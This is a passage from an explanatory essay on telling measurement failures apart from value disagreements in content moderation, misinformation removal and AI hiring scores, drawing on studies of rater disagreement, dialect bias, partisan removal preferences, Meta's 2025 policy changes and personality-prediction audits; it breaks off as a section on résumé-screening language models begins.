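The answer depends heavily on the flip rate. With the same 34%, a flip rate of 5% would mean that 30% of pairs truly disagree, and a flip rate of 15% would mean that 17% do. At about 22%, inconsistency would explain all the differences. A platform that has never collected repeat ratings cannot tell which of these cases applies to it.

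The average also does not show how disagreement is spread across comments. A quarter of pairs would disagree if every comment split people roughly 85–15, or if half the comments split people evenly and the rest divided no one. In the second case, a platform could handle the undisputed half automatically without upsetting anyone and concentrate on the others.

In this test, raters who remember their first answer may repeat it and look more consistent than they are. Waiting longer reduces this problem, but Zhang and colleagues observe that people's beliefs about toxicity change over time, so a new answer may reflect a new opinion. The worked example also assumes that everyone flips equally often, although some raters are much more careless than others.

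Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, present a model that estimates how reliable each rater is while allowing groups with different backgrounds to have different correct answers. On simulated data, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes a single correct answer and can therefore mistake a careful member of a minority for a careless rater. However, the new model assumes that everyone in a group would agree if they paid attention, which is not always true of real groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied four datasets and found that raters' gender and race helped to explain how they split. But in the two datasets with only five or six ratings per comment, some splits remained however the researchers grouped the raters. They suspect that too few people had rated each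 comment for the relevant groups to appear, and estimate that 20 raters per comment would be enough.

Investigators can run a repeat test on the classifier too. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without giving users version numbers or a change log, so a researcher could easily have mistaken a change in the classifier for a change in the models.

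### Misread dialect

Stable disagreement is not always value disagreement, because a rater can misunderstand a comment in the same way every time. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence of this in labels for African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The toxicity classifier Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. Speakers of the dialect understand the first sentence as harmless.

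Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In the smaller collection, raters were more likely to call a tweet offensive the more strongly its words suggested African American English (a correlation of 0.42). They then trained a classifier on these labels. Among tweets that raters had not marked as offensive, it wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

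These error rates are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct, so they show that the classifier added its own mistakes to any the raters had made. Some of the harm was therefore ordinary prediction error that fell more heavily on one group. The error rates cannot show how much more of the harm came from the labels themselves.

Sap and colleagues asked new raters to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The first group said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. The share that offended the raters themselves was 26.9% in the first group and 18.0% in the third, but the effect of showing the dialect on this share was too small to rule out chance.

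A repeat-rating test would not have found this problem, because a rater who doesn't know the dialect can give the same wrong answer every time. The disagreement deconvolution would count that answer as a sincere opinion. It also gives every rater an equal vote, so a rater who knows the dialect may be outvoted if most do not. That may happen in a pool like Sap and colleagues', which was 75% white. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that equal votes put minorities at a disadvantage, and a later method, jury learning, lets developers choose whose judgements to count.

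The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that a better way to test for misreading is to give raters the missing fact and see whether their answers change. This is a limited, practical version of the perfect-measurement question. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish "reducible" disagreement, which shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, from "irreducible" disagreement, which does not. If learning the dialect changes a rater's answer, the first answer was probably a measurement failure. A rater who understands the dialect and still objects to the word may have a stricter standard.

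The evidence that raters misread dialect is good but not conclusive. The comparison of labels across dialects depends on Sap and colleagues' stated assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. The experiment avoids this assumption because all three groups judged the same tweets. But some raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would produce the same results as understanding the text better.

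Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored short texts without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. It also tended to mark replies that challenge hate speech as hateful and to penalise groups that have reclaimed a slur. Outsiders could measure these biases but could not trace their source, because Jigsaw had not documented who the raters were or how they had worked.

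### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Two consistent raters can also give different labels because they are answering different questions. In Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, however, the instructions let raters apply the label if either part was true. If two raters agree that a comment is rude but won't drive anyone away, one who follows the instructions will call it toxic, while one who uses the published definition will not.

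Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recommend that developers choose in advance between two kinds of labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, which is what a researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, which is what a company enforcing its content policy needs. Developers who choose neither end up with labels that don't clearly record raters' opinions or consistently follow any rule.

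Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Every rater labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
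| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not help. Raters who received it seem to have relied on their own opinions, since they disagreed about much the same tweets as raters asked for their opinions. Raters can therefore apply their own standards even when a one-sentence policy appears to give them a shared one.

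When raters are supposed to follow a rule, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the rule or that it is unclear, and both are measurement problems. Raters who give their own opinions may disagree because their views really differ or because someone made a mistake. Asking them to rate the same comments again can help to separate the two.

Detailed guidelines get raters to agree on what a rule requires, but the raters may still think the rule is wrong, just as people may agree that a post is false but disagree about removing it. A platform could reach 94% agreement among its moderators and face as many complaints as before. The value disagreement is now between the people who write the guidelines and those who must live with them. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in this because anyone can read a written rule and challenge it, whereas a standard spread across thousands of individual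 ratings is hard to see.

Investigators can also ask raters why they differed. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three raters per comment describe what Reddit comments in six languages implied, such as whom they targeted and whether they criticised the target's behaviour or nature. For 47 English comments, the expert raters later reviewed their answers, corrected their mistakes and discussed the remaining differences. All three had originally given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of these comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as equally true, at least 72% of comments showed no real disagreement for each question. In most of the remaining cases, the raters considered the other interpretation valid but did not share it.

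The sample is very small, and the raters already agreed on the basic classification of every comment in it, such as whether it was toxic. The study therefore cannot show how much disagreement over toxicity itself would disappear in the same way. But it does show that raters can label the same comment differently merely because they noticed different things in it.

### Predicting where people will disagree

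Collecting dozens of ratings for every comment would be too expensive for a large platform, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which items will divide people. In *PLURIHARMS* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests and recorded the raters' backgrounds, values and experiences. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the scale.

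Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in the 15,000 ratings. The raters' own traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

Features of the request explain 27.3% of the variation in ratings mostly because everyone rates some requests as more harmful than others, so this figure and the 2.3% for personal traits are not shares of disagreement. Disagreement means differences between people, and Li and colleagues found that some of these depended on the subject. Political affiliation, for example, changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children. Such effects were real but small. The researchers also point out that they deliberately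 used a wide range of requests, which limited how much of the variation traits could explain. Still, the low share explained by traits suggests that a platform cannot predict someone's view of a borderline case very well from a demographic profile. The cause of the unexplained variation is unclear from these figures, and could include careless answers as well as personal values.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, replaced the first round of human raters with language models. They gave five copies of one model different instructions, each emphasising preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and gave its reasons. The researchers then measured how similar the five sets of reasons were and checked whether at least four of the five verdicts matched.

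There are four possible results, since the reasons can be similar or different and the verdicts can match or conflict. Similar reasons with conflicting verdicts are the most interesting combination because they resemble a value disagreement, in which people notice the same features of a comment but weigh them differently. If both the reasons and the verdicts differ, the copies may have understood the comment differently.

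Wawer and Chudziak compared the results with human ratings of 1,000 items from a hate speech collection. Their signal had a correlation of r = 0.41 with human disagreement, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation. The correlation was 0.34 for a measure based only on how evenly the five verdicts split, and 0.43 for a model trained on examples of human disagreement. For the 127 items with similar reasons and conflicting verdicts, it was 0.52. People disagreed most about these items, but only by a small margin, with an average disagreement of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for items on which both the reasons and the verdicts differed.

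The researchers warn that none of this shows why people disagree. In one of their examples, a comment complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. The copies focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, and those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. The split could reflect a conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech, or it could arise because the comment does not identify "these people". Knowing whether they were politicians or immigrants might settle the matter. A model's stated reasons may also be rationalisations of its verdict.

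Copies of one model can also share the same blind spots. If the model misreads a dialect, all five copies may agree on the wrong verdict, and nobody will review the comment. Wawer and Chudziak recommend the method only for choosing which comments to send to human reviewers. To find the cause, reviewers would still need to see the surrounding conversation, consult someone who knows the dialect, or judge the comment again later.

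## False posts: agreement on the facts, disagreement on removal

People can agree that a post is false and still disagree about whether a social media company should remove it. To find out how much of a dispute over removal is about the facts, investigators can use a fixed-facts test. They tell everyone whether the post is false, much as Sap and colleagues told raters a tweet's likely dialect, and see how much disagreement remains.

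### Why partisans disagree about removal

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) used this method to study why American Democrats usually want social media companies to remove more false posts than Republicans do. They considered three explanations. The usual one is a "fact gap", in which partisans disagree about removal because they disagree about what is true. The second is "party promotion", in which people want to keep falsehoods that help their own party and remove those that hurt it, whether or not they believe them. The third is a "preference gap", a value disagreement in which one party favours removal more than the other does, whichever side the posts help.

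In the summer of 2021, the researchers surveyed 1,120 people who identified with the Democratic or Republican party. Each person saw two headlines in random order, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. The headlines came from a set of 18, nine for each party, and nearly all were recent claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had labelled false. One claim was that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Another was that the Republican senator Ted Cruz had promised to believe in climate change "when Texas freezes over". The researchers told respondents that fact-checkers had found each headline to be false, then asked whether the company should remove it.

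The probability of favouring removal was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to call removal censorship (0.65, against 0.29 for Democrats) and less likely to say they would report the headline as harmful (0.27 against 0.49).

To separate party promotion from the preference gap, Appel and colleagues estimated, for each party,

support for removal = γ + β × a

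where a is 1 if the headline suits the respondent's own party and 0 if it suits the other. The difference between the two parties' values of γ is the preference gap, and β measures party promotion. For Democrats, γ was 0.75 and β was −0.11, so they were somewhat more lenient towards falsehoods that helped their side. For Republicans, γ was 0.34 and β was about zero. The preference gap was therefore 0.41, nearly four times the size of the Democrats' party promotion.

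### Respondents who still believed the headlines

The test did not fully control for disagreement about the facts. Respondents rated about 20% of the headlines "somewhat accurate" or "very accurate" even after learning that fact-checkers had rejected them. Democrats believed 11% of the pro-Republican headlines and 25% of the pro-Democrat ones. Republicans believed 21% of the pro-Democrat headlines and 32% of the pro-Republican ones.

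A rough calculation shows that these beliefs cannot explain most of the gap. On average, Democrats believed about 18% of the headlines they saw and Republicans about 27%. If people had wanted to remove all the headlines they thought were false, and only those, the parties would have differed by about 9 percentage points. The actual difference was 35 points.

Appel and colleagues first looked only at cases in which the respondent agreed that the headline was inaccurate, which left 1,084 of the Democrats' 1,346 ratings and 645 of the Republicans' 894. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want removal. People who accept a correction may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also examined eight headlines that both parties tended to judge inaccurate to about the same degree. The gap remained, although eight headlines is a very small sample.

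The last check was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, here belief in the headline. Belief accounted for about 62% of the Democrats' party promotion on removal but only a small part of the preference gap. This method assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both what people believe and what they want removed, which is hard to guarantee. However, all three checks agree, and the preference gap is large enough that a good deal of error in any one of them would not eliminate it.

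The survey does not show how durable the gap is. It may come from deep moral values or from supporters adopting their politicians' views. Appel and colleagues cite a study from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were keener than Republicans to protect free speech, so the positions can evidently change. The survey also used only political headlines, and people may feel differently about false medical advice.

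### What a perfect detector would leave unsettled

A detector that never made a mistake would flag all 18 headlines in the experiment as false, but the company using it would still have to decide what to do with them. Going by the survey, removing them would go against the wishes of 31% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, while leaving them up would go against those of 69% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans. With equal numbers from each party, about half of users would object either way.

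Even a perfect detector might not get people to agree on the facts. In the perfect-measurement question, we suppose that everyone can see the true answer, but a detector only provides a label, which people can disbelieve. Respondents in the experiment were clearly told that fact-checkers had judged the headlines false, and they still believed a fifth of them.

### Fixing the consequences as well

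Appel and colleagues fixed only one fact, whether the headline was true. Two people who agree that a post is false may still disagree about how much damage it will do, which is partly a factual question on which the evidence is mixed. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes a field experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. The researchers found no measurable effect on belief in false claims or on political polarisation. This result might reasonably make someone less keen on removal, though such an experiment could easily miss rare harms such as a violent attack.

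*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) came closer to holding the consequences fixed by stating them in the question. The researchers gave 2,564 Americans 16 invented cases each, in which someone had posted misinformation about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. They randomly varied details such as the account's number of followers, whether it had posted misinformation before, and what happened as a result. In the worst version of the election case, a violent demonstration followed and five people died.

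Respondents chose to remove the posts more than half the time on every topic, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. They were 9 percentage points more likely to remove a post with severe consequences than one with none, and 19 points more likely to suspend the account. A repeat offence made removal 4 points more likely and suspension 17 points more likely. The account holder's party made little difference.

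Facts about harm affect whether people would remove a post, but at every level of harm, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to do so. When Kozyreva and colleagues asked people to choose between protecting free expression and preventing disinformation, 64% of Republicans chose free expression and 66% of Democrats chose preventing disinformation.

In this experiment too, some of the difference came from beliefs about the posts. 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump. People with accurate beliefs were much more willing to remove false posts, but a party gap remained among them. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, since people with accurate beliefs may differ in other ways.

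Holocaust denial is the most informative case because the parties agreed on the history. Only about 5% of respondents, regardless of party, rejected the statement that six million Jews died. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which a majority of Republicans favoured removal, but Appel and colleagues still cite a 30% partisan difference over removing it. Agreement about the facts may have narrowed the dispute, although people may also want Holocaust denial removed because they find it especially offensive.

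### Agreement that partisans do not notice

Some of the disagreement people perceive does not exist. In Solomon, Hall and colleagues' *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), 3,357 Americans decided whether they would remove hateful posts or deactivate the accounts behind them. The posts varied in the group they attacked, the severity of the language, and the author's party and position in society. Respondents then predicted what a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would do.

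Democrats and Republicans both gave higher priority to removing posts against Black people and Jews than posts against white people, and both were more likely to remove posts with more severe language. The researchers had expected each party to protect the groups it is associated with. Neither party was harsher on posts from the other side. The main exception to the shared pattern was posts against Palestinians, which Democrats but not Republicans ranked above posts against white people.

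Respondents often misjudged which posts their political opponents would remove. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against white people and underestimated how often they would remove posts against Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts against white people and against Jews. Survey results like these could correct such mistaken beliefs about other people's values without anyone changing their mind about speech.

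This finding only partly contradicts the preference gap. Solomon and colleagues distinguish which hate speech people want removed from how much they want removed. Democrats were still roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove most kinds of post, and the gap reached 24.9 points for dehumanising language.

A company that moderates posts with a classifier has to choose a threshold, the score above which it removes them. People who agree about which posts are worse can largely agree on how the classifier should rank them. Their disagreement is about the threshold, and improving the ranking will not resolve it.

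### The same post in ten countries

A single threshold is even harder to defend across borders. For *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026), Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries an extremely hateful post, adapted from an example in the rules of the social network X. The post called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded that they be punished. The researchers varied only whether it attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. The wording was otherwise the same for everyone, and the post made no claim that a fact-checker could test, so the kind of fact gap that Appel and colleagues studied could hardly arise.

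Overall, 72.4% of respondents wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. Support for these measures was 82.1% in France but 56.1% in the United States, where 14.4% wanted the platform to do nothing. A company that always removed such posts would be following the majority in both countries, but it would face far more opposition in the United States.

Theocharis and colleagues also asked respondents beforehand to rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how they weighed free speech against protection from harm. In every country, people who put more weight on protection were more likely to favour removal or suspension. The difference between people near the two ends of the scale ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. Political ideology predicted these preferences less consistently and made no clear difference in Slovakia or South Africa.

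The link with values is partly expected, because a general question about speech and harm is close to asking whether someone would remove a harmful post. The link also doesn't show why people hold these values. Someone may favour protection from harm because they believe that hateful posts lead to violence, and evidence could change that belief. The study is therefore better evidence that the disagreement exists in many countries than that it would remain if people agreed on every fact.

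### Meta's change of policy in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, made several changes that combined a choice of values with a choice about errors. It announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and which appear only if people with differing views find them helpful. CNN (2025) reported that Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for instance by allowing users to call women "household objects or property". Meta also cut back the automated systems that looked for threats, hate and harassment, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*.

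The new hateful conduct rules were a decision about values, since no improvement in detection could show whether people should be free to make such remarks. The cut in automation is harder to classify. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and misses 200 that break the rules. After the company raises the threshold, the system removes 500 posts, 25 of them wrongly, and misses 625. The company has prevented 75 wrongful removals but left up 425 more posts that break its rules. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error matters. A better classifier could have reduced both, so we cannot tell from wrongful removals alone whether a company has improved its system or changed its priorities.

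Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes much less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure because it does not automatically change with the number of removals. Meta first published it for the third quarter of 2025, when it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Without figures from before the policy change, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in mistakes came from greater accuracy.

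Missed posts are harder to count. Meta estimates "prevalence", the share of what users see that breaks its rules, and says it has stayed steady in most categories. One exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed this rise to world events, but it had attributed some earlier increases, including one in bullying on Facebook, largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The trend therefore partly reflects changes in how Meta measures prevalence.

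Prevalence also includes only content that the current rules forbid. When Meta permits a kind of insult, that insult no longer counts toward prevalence, however many people see it. The rate of violations can stay steady even if users see more content that the old rules would have banned.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to measure the effects from outside Meta. It collected comments on Facebook posts by members of Congress from the six months before and after the change, and used an AI system to find those likely to break Meta's current rules. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports a sharp rise in the number of these comments. But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* notes that the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million,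 so the share likely to break the rules rose less than the number did.

| Type of comment | Count before | Count after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate speech became about 70% more common per comment, while the rate of bullying did not change. The politicians still received four times as many threats, so the raw counts matter to them. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of weaker enforcement because the president also changed during the period, and the researchers partly blamed greater exposure to political content. Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both findings could be correct, since comments to members of Congress are a tiny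 and unusual part of what people see on Facebook.

Meta did not change its rule on removing false posts. It says in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The main change for other false posts in the United States was who adds the correction.

By Meta's account, notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checks did, but they often appear on different posts. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. The figure for X's older notes programme was 20.5%. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) later reviewed 6,519 notes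 from the month before the November midterm elections. About a quarter concerned American politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked it to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes (*Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, The Straits Times, 2026). Meta pointed to its 1.4 million American contributors and more than 50,000 notes, but Mündges objected that such totals are little evidence of whether the notes work (*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, 2026). According to the Oversight Board, Meta has promised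 to release data comparable to X's, but Mantzarlis found that, as of early November, the company was publishing only a page of links to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours.

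## Hiring scores that do not measure what they claim

Employers cannot look up an applicant's conscientiousness or suitability for a job the way people arguing about a false post can look up a fact-checker's verdict. Many still buy software that vendors say can measure these qualities from a résumé, a LinkedIn profile, a computer game or a recorded video interview.

A personality score helps an employer choose better staff only if it measures the trait and the trait predicts how well people do the job. Whether both conditions hold is a question of fact. Even complete evidence on them would not settle whether employers should choose people by personality at all, which is a question of values.

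### The irrelevant-change test

In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined two products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both use machine learning to turn the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile into scores for dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. These traits come from a personality test called DiSC, whose own website advises against using it to screen applicants. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied much more. Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, but did not say how many used them for hiring rather than for other purposes, such as sales.

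The researchers collected résumés, LinkedIn profiles and Twitter accounts from 94 volunteers. Between November 2020 and September 2021 they scored the same people repeatedly, each time trying to change only one thing. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of score sets. A correlation of 1 means both sets rank people in the same order, and a correlation near 0 means the rankings are unrelated. A standard textbook on psychological testing recommends a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for tests that inform decisions about individuals.

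| What changed | Product | Correlation, from the least to the most stable trait |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé as PDF or plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Résumé as PDF or Word file | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Link to LinkedIn profile added to résumé | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Résumé (with no LinkedIn link) or LinkedIn profile | Humantic AI | −0.31 to 0.30 |
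| Same résumé a month later | Crystal | 1.00 |
| Same résumé a month later | Humantic AI | 0.96 to 1.00 |

Employers often interview only the top scorers, and a correlation of 0.82 still allows large changes in who those are. If scores follow a bell curve, about four in ten of the applicants in the top tenth under one file format would fall outside the top tenth under the other. At a correlation of 0.95, about one in five would.

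A personality trait is supposed to be a lasting feature of a person. Saving a résumé as a PDF does not change how dominant the applicant is, so the difference between the two scores must come from the file or from the way the software reads it. To that extent, the score does not measure the trait. The part of the score that stays the same may not measure personality either, because both files contain the same words and the software may be responding to those.

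The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is more damaging. Both companies let employers rank a candidate scored from a résumé against one scored from LinkedIn, which makes sense only if the two sources give similar scores for the same person. Two nearly unrelated scores cannot both be good measures of the same trait, and even if one is, an employer would have no way of knowing which.

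Checking averages would not have revealed the problem, because Crystal's median dominance score was 5 in every run even though individuals moved up and down the ranking.

Rhea and colleagues traced part of Humantic AI's instability to the way it handled LinkedIn links. When a résumé contained one, the software apparently took its information from LinkedIn and ignored the résumé. It also stored the connection between the profile and any email address in the document. When the researchers later submitted a blank page containing only that address, they got the same personality score. In one case, the software connected a volunteer's profile to the email address of someone listed as a reference.

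The same method, an irrelevant-change test, can help diagnose other systems. Investigators alter something that everyone agrees should not matter and check whether the score changes. If it does, the system has a measurement failure, whatever anyone thinks about using personality in hiring. A steady score proves much less, because a system can be consistent without measuring personality. Crystal gave identical scores a month apart, but a program that counted the letters in each résumé would do the same.

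The test also depends on agreement about what is irrelevant. File format is clearly irrelevant, but writing style may not be, because clear communication can be a legitimate job requirement (Alsayed, 2026, *When AI Should Not Decide*).

The audit was limited to volunteers with an average age of 26, and it did not test the "job fit" scores that employers may rely on most. Some comparisons for Humantic AI used scores produced four months apart, so software updates may explain part of the change. Both products may also have improved since 2021. But these limits matter little for Crystal's file-format result, because its scores for the same plain text did not change over a month.

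### Checking scores against job performance

A stable score may still be useless for hiring. The usual check is to compare people's scores with their later job performance. The correlation between the two is called criterion validity.

Neither Humantic AI nor Crystal had published a study of this kind that outsiders could examine. Humantic AI advertised an accuracy of 80–100% and Crystal 80%, according to Rhea and colleagues, but neither explained how it had calculated the figure. Crystal relied partly on users' ratings of its profiles, which show whether people find a description convincing, not whether it predicts their work.

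Job performance is also hard to measure. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often rate the same employee differently. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) combined many studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between supervisors' ratings of overall performance. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimated it at 0.65, with lower agreement about managers (0.57) than about other staff (0.68).

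Inconsistent measures make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Psychologists call this attenuation and estimate it with the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

Suppose a trait has a true correlation of 0.5 with job performance, the test of the trait has a reliability of 0.6, and the supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.52. The observed correlation is then

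0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.52) ≈ 0.28

With the newer figure of 0.65 for the reliability of the performance ratings, the correlation between test scores and ratings would be about 0.31. With perfectly reliable ratings, it would be 0.39. The 0.39 figure is the best guide to the test's practical usefulness, because the employer wants to predict people's real performance but has to use the test with all its flaws.

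An observed correlation of 0.28 could therefore come from a trait that matters a good deal but the employer measures badly, or from one that matters little but the employer measures well. Telling these apart requires measuring the two reliabilities separately.

The formula corrects only for random error. If supervisors consistently overrate confident talkers, a test that favours confident talkers will appear to predict performance.

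Only people who got the job have ratings, a problem known as selective labels that also affects credit scoring. Employees' test scores usually vary less than applicants' because the employer has already rejected the weakest applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it lowers the correlation between scores and ratings. Suppose an employer finds a correlation of 0.25 among its staff. The standard correction raises the estimate to about 0.35 if employees' scores are 70% as spread out as applicants' scores, but to only 0.28 if they are 90% as spread out. The corrected estimate therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which researchers often do not have.

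### The 2022 revision

For more than twenty years, the best-known summary of which hiring methods work was a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that such reviews had overcorrected for range restriction.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the mistake in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. In some studies, researchers test applicants and later measure how those hired perform. In others, they test current employees, whom the employer hired by some other method. Range restriction can be large in the first kind of study but is usually small in the second, because the employer did not choose these people by their scores on the test. Reviewers had applied corrections from the first kind to all the studies, although about 80% were of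 the second kind. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for one.

The table gives some of the old and new estimates. The last column converts each new estimate into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would do the job better, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Choosing between them at random would give 50%.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
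|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Extraversion | – | 0.11 | 54% |

Personality predicts job performance only weakly, even when measured with established tests. Tests that ask how people behave at work predict it somewhat better than general ones, with correlations of 0.25 for conscientiousness and 0.21 for extraversion. A product that guesses these traits from a résumé adds its own errors to this weak relationship.

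Results also vary widely between studies around these averages. For structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, the middle 80% of estimates run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer that buys a method with a good average can still get a poor version of it.

Many practitioners welcomed the new figures because their own studies had never matched the old ones. But Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can be substantial among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues accepted this, but only for cases where the employer had hired a small share of applicants using something very similar to the test, which they considered implausible for most of the studies. Other critics pointed out that earlier reviews had found similar observed correlations in both types of study, which would be surprising if range restriction were much greater in one type.

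This objection has some merit, so the new estimates may be too low for some methods, particularly cognitive tests. But newer data also support lower estimates. A review of 113 studies from this century, which Sackett and colleagues cite, put the validity of cognitive tests at 0.23 after correcting for range restriction. The dispute matters less for personality measures, where the estimates are already low.

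In 2023 Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for a comparable body of evidence on games and automated video interviews. One large field experiment has since provided some evidence on AI interviewers. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel assigned 53,660 applications to either an AI or a human interviewer. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more job starts and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and made the decisions, so the experiment shows that an AI can conduct a useful interview but does not show that its scores would be valid. Performance records, available for only some of the people hired, showed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

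### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now also ask a general-purpose language model to compare résumés. Researchers cannot easily check its choices against job performance, but they can construct cases with a known right answer.

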